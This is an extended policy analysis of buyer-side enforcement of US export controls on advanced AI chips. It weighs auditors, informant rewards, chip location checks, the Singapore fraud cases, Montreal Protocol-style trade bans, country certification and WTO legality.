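Ownership checks can find a false buyer before the chips leave the seller. But NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially "self-representations". An official therefore needs other evidence to check them against, such as corporate filings or a power contract.

Commercial software can search those filings quickly, but it can't find an owner who isn't in the data. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS eventually accredit such software and set minimum standards for how many companies it covers. Even then, an investigation can take years. C4ADS says Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and by November 2026 the Justice Department had taken over the case without reaching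 a public conclusion, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

A buyer's source of money may be harder to hide than its owner. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston company, Hao Global, whose founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The operation used falsified shipping records and shell transactions, but investigators found more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. A rule requiring large buyers to disclose who financed their purchases would give their banks a reason to ask about such transfers, much as the threat of sanctions made banks question payments from Russia. A smuggler could still route the money through several countries first.

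### Private auditors

If a government has too few inspectors, it could make buyers hire private ones. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire an audit firm accredited by BIS. The firm would be responsible for detecting diversion, through site visits and other methods. Private auditors would replace the central inspectorate, but inspections would still be needed and the owner would still have to let the auditor in. BIS would have to supervise a few firms instead of visiting hundreds of data centres, and competition might lead the firms to find cheaper methods.

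Competition could also lead auditors to find less. An importer that chooses and pays its auditor will prefer one that causes no trouble, and an auditor with a reputation for reporting missing chips may lose customers. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) provides some evidence from clothing factories that it matters who employs the auditor. It used data from a global clothing brand that obtained its auditors in four ways, and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations.

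The result suggests that auditors work better for an organisation that wants accurate findings. It doesn't suggest that chip importers should audit themselves, because the brand's employees were checking somebody else's factories. BIS could imitate this arrangement by choosing each importer's auditor, collecting the fee itself and having a different firm recheck a sample of sites. It would also have to withdraw accreditation from firms that repeatedly missed problems.

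### Rewards for informants

A large smuggling operation needs drivers, technicians and accountants, and any of them might report it. Singapore's server investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) recommends paying informants through a programme modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

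In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to do this, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and sent it to the House of Representatives, which must also approve it. Under the programme described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a secure website for reports within 120 days of the bill becoming law, and start a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report.

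The reward is a share of the fine the government collects, so shell companies weaken it too. On a collected fine of $4.5 million, an informant would get between $450,000 and $1.35 million. If the government could collect only $50,000, the informant would get at most $15,000, which few people would think worth the risk of exposing a criminal network. In such cases, a share of the value of seized chips would be a better incentive.

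The bill also forbids employers to fire or harass informants, but American law can do little to protect a warehouse worker in Johor whose local employer learns of the report. A receiving country that wants such reports would need its own protections for informants. Rewards will probably work best against the biggest schemes, because more people know about them and the fines are larger. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

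### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to check on exported chips:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | High | Entry to the data centre |
| Random requests to return chips | High | No entry, but the owner must remove and send chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | None |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | The owner must install equipment on site |
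| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staff must film inside the site |
| Thorough customer and ownership checks | Medium | None |
| Audits of the exporter's customer checks | Medium | None |
| Audits of computing sold to cloud customers | Medium | Internal usage and billing records |
| Tracing export documents | Low | None |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Low | None |

Avellar and Grunewald judged the methods against three kinds of adversary: well-funded state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to sell to forbidden buyers. A method rated high is difficult for all of them to evade. A sophisticated adversary could get around one rated medium, and an adversary with moderate resources could defeat one rated low. They included only methods they thought could start within about a year, so the table leaves out anything that needs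 a new kind of chip.

Owners can deceive even inspectors who visit in person, by preparing what they will see. Video is easier to fake, because software can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give unexpected instructions during the video session, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Several imperfect checks can catch many more smugglers than one. If three independent checks each have a 10% chance of catching a smuggler, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In the earlier example, this reduces the necessary penalty from $4.5 million to about $1.3 million. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, but a forged lease could fool the exporter, the auditor and the licensing officer if all three rely on it.

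Random return requests are the most interesting method for a government without inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that had gone to China would be unlikely to get back in time. The method is much better at finding large diversions than small ones. If a company with 800 chips had secretly sold 160, a request for ten would have an 89% chance of catching it, because each chip requested would have a one-in-five chance of being missing. If the company had sold only eight, the chance would be less than 10%.

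The owner could hand over a replica, or put the requested serial number on another chip, so the embassy would need trained staff as well as secure storage. Buyers might also object to giving expensive hardware to a foreign government. The receiving state could avoid that objection by collecting the chips itself, if the United States trusted it to report the results.

### Asking the chip where it is

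A location check can use signal delay because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its own secret key. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres on the round trip, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen would take 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre.

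A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so a chip that really is in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to reply on a busy network. If the authorities accept such delays to avoid false alarms, a smuggler with a fast private line from Shenzhen might pass the check. The authorities can set a stricter limit if they put landmarks close to the data centres, but an adversary who took over a landmark could fake the measurements.

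Location checks also can't find a chip while it is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. A registered chip that never responds is a reason to ask questions, but a smuggler may have months before anyone can be sure the chip isn't just waiting for a new data center to be finished. The checks don't show who is using a chip, so they don't help with chips that are rented out.

The method looks inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The high rating still deserves some caution because nobody has tested the method against well-funded smugglers with a strong reason to defeat it.

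Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. It would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the Trump administration had discussed the bill and two related ones with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

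Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for either tracking location or monitoring inventory, so the Commerce Department may have some choice. The bill to reward informants is not among the three measures the negotiators agreed to include.

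An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Other executives said it would discourage export deals and leave more of the world market to Chinese competitors. Nvidia weakened the feasibility argument at the end of November, when it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, since some buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company. A buyer that gets its chips from a smuggler also has no contract with Nvidia requiring it to run the software.

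### Prosecuting the buyer for the lie

Singapore's server case is the leading example of a government prosecuting buyers for false statements about who would use AI hardware. Prosecutors allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the local Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A fourth defendant allegedly told Super Micro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out.

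The fraud charges have a practical advantage over smuggling charges because prosecutors don't have to prove that anything reached China. The servers went on to Malaysia, and in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said it wasn't clear whether that was their final destination, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. A fraud charge depends on whether the buyer lied to the supplier, and investigators can look for evidence of that in emails and contracts in Singapore.

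In November 2026 the authorities pursued buyers further along the chain, bringing 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, who allegedly consented to money-laundering offences by Superphi and NJ Global Financial while he was a key officer of both companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that police allege the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

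If that charge succeeds, Singapore will have something close to a buyer's duty of care without a law on AI chips. A company that buys servers would need to consider how the seller got them, because goods that the first buyer obtained by lying can be criminal property when the second buys them. But the duty would depend on proving the original fraud. The servers cost only about $109,000 each on average, which is consistent with the authorities' statement that some may not contain Nvidia chips.

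Five people and six companies now face charges in the case, and the allegations remain unproven. The first three defendants were charged in February 2025, and by July 2026 none of the four people then accused had entered a plea, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

Shi could go to prison for up to ten years on each charge, and each company could be fined S$1 million or twice the proceeds of the crime, whichever is higher. A fine of twice the smuggler's gain deters smuggling only if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Below that, the expected fine is smaller than the expected gain from smuggling undetected. This calculation leaves out prison, which a director can't avoid by dissolving the company. The police have also forbidden the sale of a house worth about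 S$55 million in connection with the case and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Freezing assets early is one of the better ways to deal with shell companies, because it keeps the money from disappearing while the case goes on.

Singapore has an unusual opportunity to bring such cases, because companies sign many chip deals there and it can punish lies in those deals even if the servers end up elsewhere. It accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but its government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to Singapore for use in data centres there.

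### Who follows up the alarms?

All these methods produce suspicions that somebody has to investigate, and BIS already has trouble doing that. According to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), a Commerce Department audit found that regulators weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's outdated technology and small budget. Even the $450 million requested for 2027 is only about 0.2% of what Nvidia earned from data-centre products in its latest financial year, and BIS also has to control many other goods.

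Software could compare documents and serial numbers, but it would also flag many honest companies. If 20 of 1,000 buyers were smuggling, a check that flagged half of the smugglers and 5% of the others would flag ten smugglers and 49 honest companies. If each case took an investigator two weeks, investigating all 59 would take 118 weeks, or between two and three people working for a year. That is manageable, and far less work than visiting all 1,000 sites. But the check would still miss ten smugglers, and the investigators would need cooperation from the countries where the buyers are.

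## What if the buyer's government wants the chips?

A government that wants restricted AI chips has little reason to punish the companies that obtain them. This is the most serious objection to buyer-side controls, because only a state with authority over a buyer can easily enforce a duty on it. Most smuggled chips end up with buyers under China's authority, and China is unlikely to prosecute a university for breaking an American rule. A duty on buyers could therefore burden honest companies in Penang and Frankfurt without stopping the buyers that most concern the United States.

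The objection is just as strong for unsafe transfers, because a government building AI for its army can exempt its own data centres from any security conditions it sets for private ones.

Supporters of buyer-side rules can reply that transit countries may still cooperate, that a treaty could penalise countries that don't, or that an international body could certify each country's controls as a whole.

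### Binding buyers in transit countries

Before it reaches China, a smuggled chip usually belongs to a company in a third country. Some of these countries are willing to act, and Singapore and Taiwan have charged people over diverted servers. A transit country may also want to keep the chips, which gives it a reason to police the buyers. Malaysia, for example, wants data centres for the investment and jobs they bring, and it gets neither from a server that is sent on to Shenzhen. If the United States responded to diversion by licensing fewer chips for Malaysia, honest data centres there would suffer too.

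A trading centre has less to lose, because its brokers profit by reselling the chips elsewhere. Hong Kong is the obvious example, and its government answers to Beijing.

If only some transit countries cooperate, smuggling gets more expensive but doesn't stop. Suppose a broker can sell a server in China for $700,000 more than it cost, and the cheapest route costs $100,000 in freight, bribes and false papers. If the countries on that route start checking buyers, the broker might have to spend $300,000 on another route. The profit would fall from $600,000 to $400,000, which is still enough to make smuggling worthwhile.

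### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

A treaty could give reluctant governments a reason to take part by cutting off trade with those that stay out. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments agreed to cut and later phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

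The protocol limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 therefore consumed 80. From 1993, it could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the protocol. If 20 of the 30 tonnes it exported went to those countries, its consumption counted as 100, and it might have to sell less at home to stay within its limit. The OECD explains that this gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

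Starting in 1990, members also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and a later amendment banned exports to non-members from 1993. Another ban covered non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member that obeyed the limits and reported its data.

These bans threatened countries that exported such products, including South Korea, which joined in 1992. China and India were harder to persuade because they had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Their example is the closest to the problem with AI chips, and it suggests that a trade ban alone may not win over a large country that wants the goods.

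Business interests also helped. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, some chemical companies, including major American ones, were already patenting substitutes and expected to benefit from a faster switch to them. The chip industry has no similar reason to support a ban, since Nvidia loses sales whenever the United States cuts off a country, and its Chinese competitors may gain them.

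Smuggling continued between members of the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries had ten more years to phase out CFCs, so their factories could go on making them after American and European factories had mostly stopped. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States. They often passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which did not count towards the production limits. In 1997, members agreed to license all imports and exports of the chemicals, including used and recycled ones. Governments could then identify the authorised importers and compare their records with the exporting country's.

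Licensing didn't stop a country from breaking the rules at home. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman point to a rise in emissions of one CFC from China after its factories should have stopped making it. Scientists discovered the rise by measuring the air in neighbouring countries, a method that can't detect a hidden data centre.

### When does a threat enforce itself?

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that states usually act in their own interest, so a treaty has to make cooperation benefit them. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) says that an effective climate treaty must attract members, get them to comply and require them to change a lot. A treaty that does only one or two of these things fails. For example, countries will happily join a treaty that requires nothing of them, but it won't change what they do.

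A treaty that bans trade with outsiders can attract members because the ban costs outsiders more as the treaty grows. Suppose a country gains $200 million a year by staying outside an agreement on AI chips, because its brokers can sell to anyone, but loses $50 million a year for each member that refuses to trade with it. If the agreement has three members, the country loses $150 million and is still better off outside, but with five it loses $250 million and would do better to join. Once most countries are members, none of them wants to leave, and they rarely need to carry out the ban.

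This works only if outsiders believe the threat. Barrett gives the example of American tariffs on steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to start.

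A threat is easier to carry out when doing so also benefits the country making it. If only some countries restrict a polluting industry, production tends to move to the others, and the countries with restrictions can protect their own companies by blocking imports from the rest. This helped make the Montreal Protocol's bans believable. A state that cut off a buyer of AI chips would instead hurt its own companies. During the Cold War, the United States never cut off aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods. Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

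A threat to withhold chips can put little pressure on China, which is already managing without them. The United States withholds its best chips from China, and Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The members of an agreement would have to threaten other trade as well, which would cost them much more.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if it had written international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

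In one version, a country would have to adopt both trade bans to get its own certificate. Governments tend to leave punishing an offender to each other because it normally takes political effort. Under this version, sparing an uncertified country would take effort instead, because a government would have to change the rules or risk losing its own certificate.

The standards could include duties on chip buyers. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought from the makers, protect AI models from theft and report customers who trained the most advanced ones.

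The proposal would give a country's exporters a stake in its chip controls. For example, a company might make medical scanners with software trained in its own country. If the country tolerated chip smuggling and lost its certificate, the company would lose its foreign customers. It would then have a reason to press its government to act against the smugglers, even though it had never bought a restricted chip.

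There are precedents in other industries. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's government doesn't oversee them to international standards. Countries have also adopted rules against money laundering under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell, so the figures mainly show that countries adopted the rules.

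The ban on goods would be very hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether the designer of a chair used an AI model from an uncertified country. Barrett raises a similar problem with taxing imports by the carbon emitted in making them, because making two identical products can cause very different emissions. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Withholding chips from uncertified countries would be much simpler.

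Major powers also have fewer shared interests on AI than on nuclear weapons, where every country that has them wants to stop others from getting them. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important country left their proposed scheme, others might follow. The scheme also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so it doesn't deal with a government that wants chips for its army.

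Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting the regime with a few major countries whose trade policies would push others to join. The closest existing arrangement is the American system of country groups, in which BIS can lower the status of a country that tolerates evasion. But the United States decides alone, and the affected country has no international standard it can use to challenge the decision.

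### Home-made chips, stockpiles and rented computers

All of these measures have less effect on a country that makes its own chips. China's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but the threat to withhold Nvidia's will matter less as China's improve. For now, the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. They think no country could now build a secret factory for frontier chips. But if China refuses to join the agreement, it has no need to keep its factories secret.

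Stockpiles are another weakness. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a ban might buy chips in advance. In a stockpile of 100,000 chips, about 98,000 would still work after four years if 0.45% failed each year, the replacement rate in one study. Newer chips would be faster, but better algorithms let developers do more with old ones. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, an old stockpile would become considerably more useful over time.

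Developers can also rent chips in a member country without importing any. Barnett nevertheless recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them remote access instead, because this keeps the chips in a few large data centres that governments can find. This tradeoff would be reasonable only if data centres had to identify their customers.

Staying out can become more profitable as other countries join. In the earlier example, an outsider gained $200 million a year. If nine countries join and the smugglers all move to the last one outside, its gain might rise to $600 million, while its loss from the trade ban would be only $450 million. Barnett thinks governments might manage a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if the holdouts had many untracked chips.

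### What AI agreements leave to inspectors

Controls on chip transfers can limit who gets new chips, but most proposals for international AI agreements also rely on inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight of them:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Inspections at short notice where someone suspects cheating | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
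| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Detection of illegal chip trade | 2 |

Few of the proposals include export controls, but the others don't necessarily reject them. Four of the eight are about methods of checking and don't set out a complete agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who do include export controls, compare their system to a tripod whose legs are trade and production rules, tracing chips, and building limits into the chips.

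Under the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, authorities would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and normally not let it go anywhere else. If this worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Requiring buyers to register chips on arrival would suit this arrangement well, because it would confirm that each chip had reached its monitored data centre.

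These records matter most for small data centres, which are hard to find in other ways. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a tiny sample. A government trying to hide a data centre might conceal a much larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

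The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept the checks or how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are doing. A company can import 5,000 chips lawfully, report their location accurately and use them to train a forbidden model. The proposals would check for this using inspectors, cameras and methods such as rerunning part of a declared training job to see if the result matches. If governments didn't trust these methods, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust.

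Technology may eventually replace some of this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and found that those most needed to verify treaties are the least developed. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips.

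### Who pays for the controls?

The controls harm honest buyers even when smugglers avoid them. A strict supplier may refuse customers in a country it considers risky, as Nvidia apparently did when it shortened its list of approved buyers in Asia. A company that loses its supply this way bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to other countries.

Small firms pay proportionately more, because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the order. If a buyer spends $50,000 a year on a lawyer and an auditor, that adds nearly 12% to the price of 16 chips at $27,000 each, but less than 0.02% to the price of 10,000. Exempting small orders would help, though smugglers could then split their orders to qualify.

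Poorer countries may not have officials who can check a data centre's papers. Trager and colleagues propose letting these countries ask an international organisation to monitor companies for them, which would cost less than setting up their own agency. The Montreal Protocol went further by giving poorer countries both money and extra time. Nobody has offered transit countries comparable help with AI chips. Indonesia's government, for example, could fairly ask why it should pay customs officers to enforce an American policy.

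Some importing countries will object even if someone else pays. If small buyers can only rent, a developing country may depend permanently on foreign data centres, whose owners can cut it off. Its officials may also see the rules as a way for rich countries to keep their lead. Trager and colleagues expect less advanced states to be wary of any process that excludes them. They would reserve seats for these states on the organisation's board, but that wouldn't settle the argument over who gets chips.

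### Do WTO rules allow import controls on chips?

WTO law restricts import controls but allows exceptions for security measures. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members to restrict imports or exports, expressly including through import licences, except by duties, taxes or other charges. A ban on importing certain chips, or a licence that officials can refuse, would therefore break the rule unless an exception applied.

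Milder controls carry less legal risk. Another WTO agreement allows automatic licences, which a government grants to every applicant, provided the licences don't restrict trade. A government could probably use these to register chips on arrival. It could also require all owners of AI chips to keep records if it treated imported and domestic chips equally.

Stricter controls could fall under a WTO exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass this test if they worked and followed agreed international standards. No such standards exist yet for chip buyers. A country that challenged an import licence could also argue that a register would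 be enough.

The security exception in Article XXI looks broader. A member may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. These concern nuclear materials, trade in arms or other goods to supply a military, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed:

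| Case | Measure | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, 2019 | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory | The exception applied, because relations had become an emergency |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 2020 | Saudi Arabia blocked a Qatari broadcaster's access to lawyers and did not prosecute piracy of its programmes | The exception covered the first measure but not the second |
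| US steel and aluminium tariffs, 2022 | The United States taxed imports from many countries | The exception did not apply, because excess steel capacity was not an emergency |
| US labels for Hong Kong goods, 2022 | The United States required labels saying the goods came from China | The exception did not apply, because tensions were not serious enough |

In the Russian case, the panel held that judges can decide whether an emergency exists. The country then defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Saudi Arabia's security claim in the piracy case failed this last test because letting pirates copy sports broadcasts had nothing to do with its security.

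These rulings make it risky to rely on general tension between the United States and China. A supplying state might do better to argue that it is restricting goods for a foreign military, at least where it has evidence of military buyers. A transit country would find it harder to justify licences for ordinary data centres on security grounds.

But the buyer's government may never have to defend its import controls at the WTO. Only governments can bring cases there, and the United States and Taiwan are unlikely to challenge controls that help them enforce their own rules. China might complain about a transit country that refused to let chips leave, and it began a dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022. Even if China won, the losing country could block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The United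 States did this after both of its defeats in 2022. A Malaysian minister deciding whether to license chip imports probably has more to fear from Chinese retaliation than from a WTO panel.
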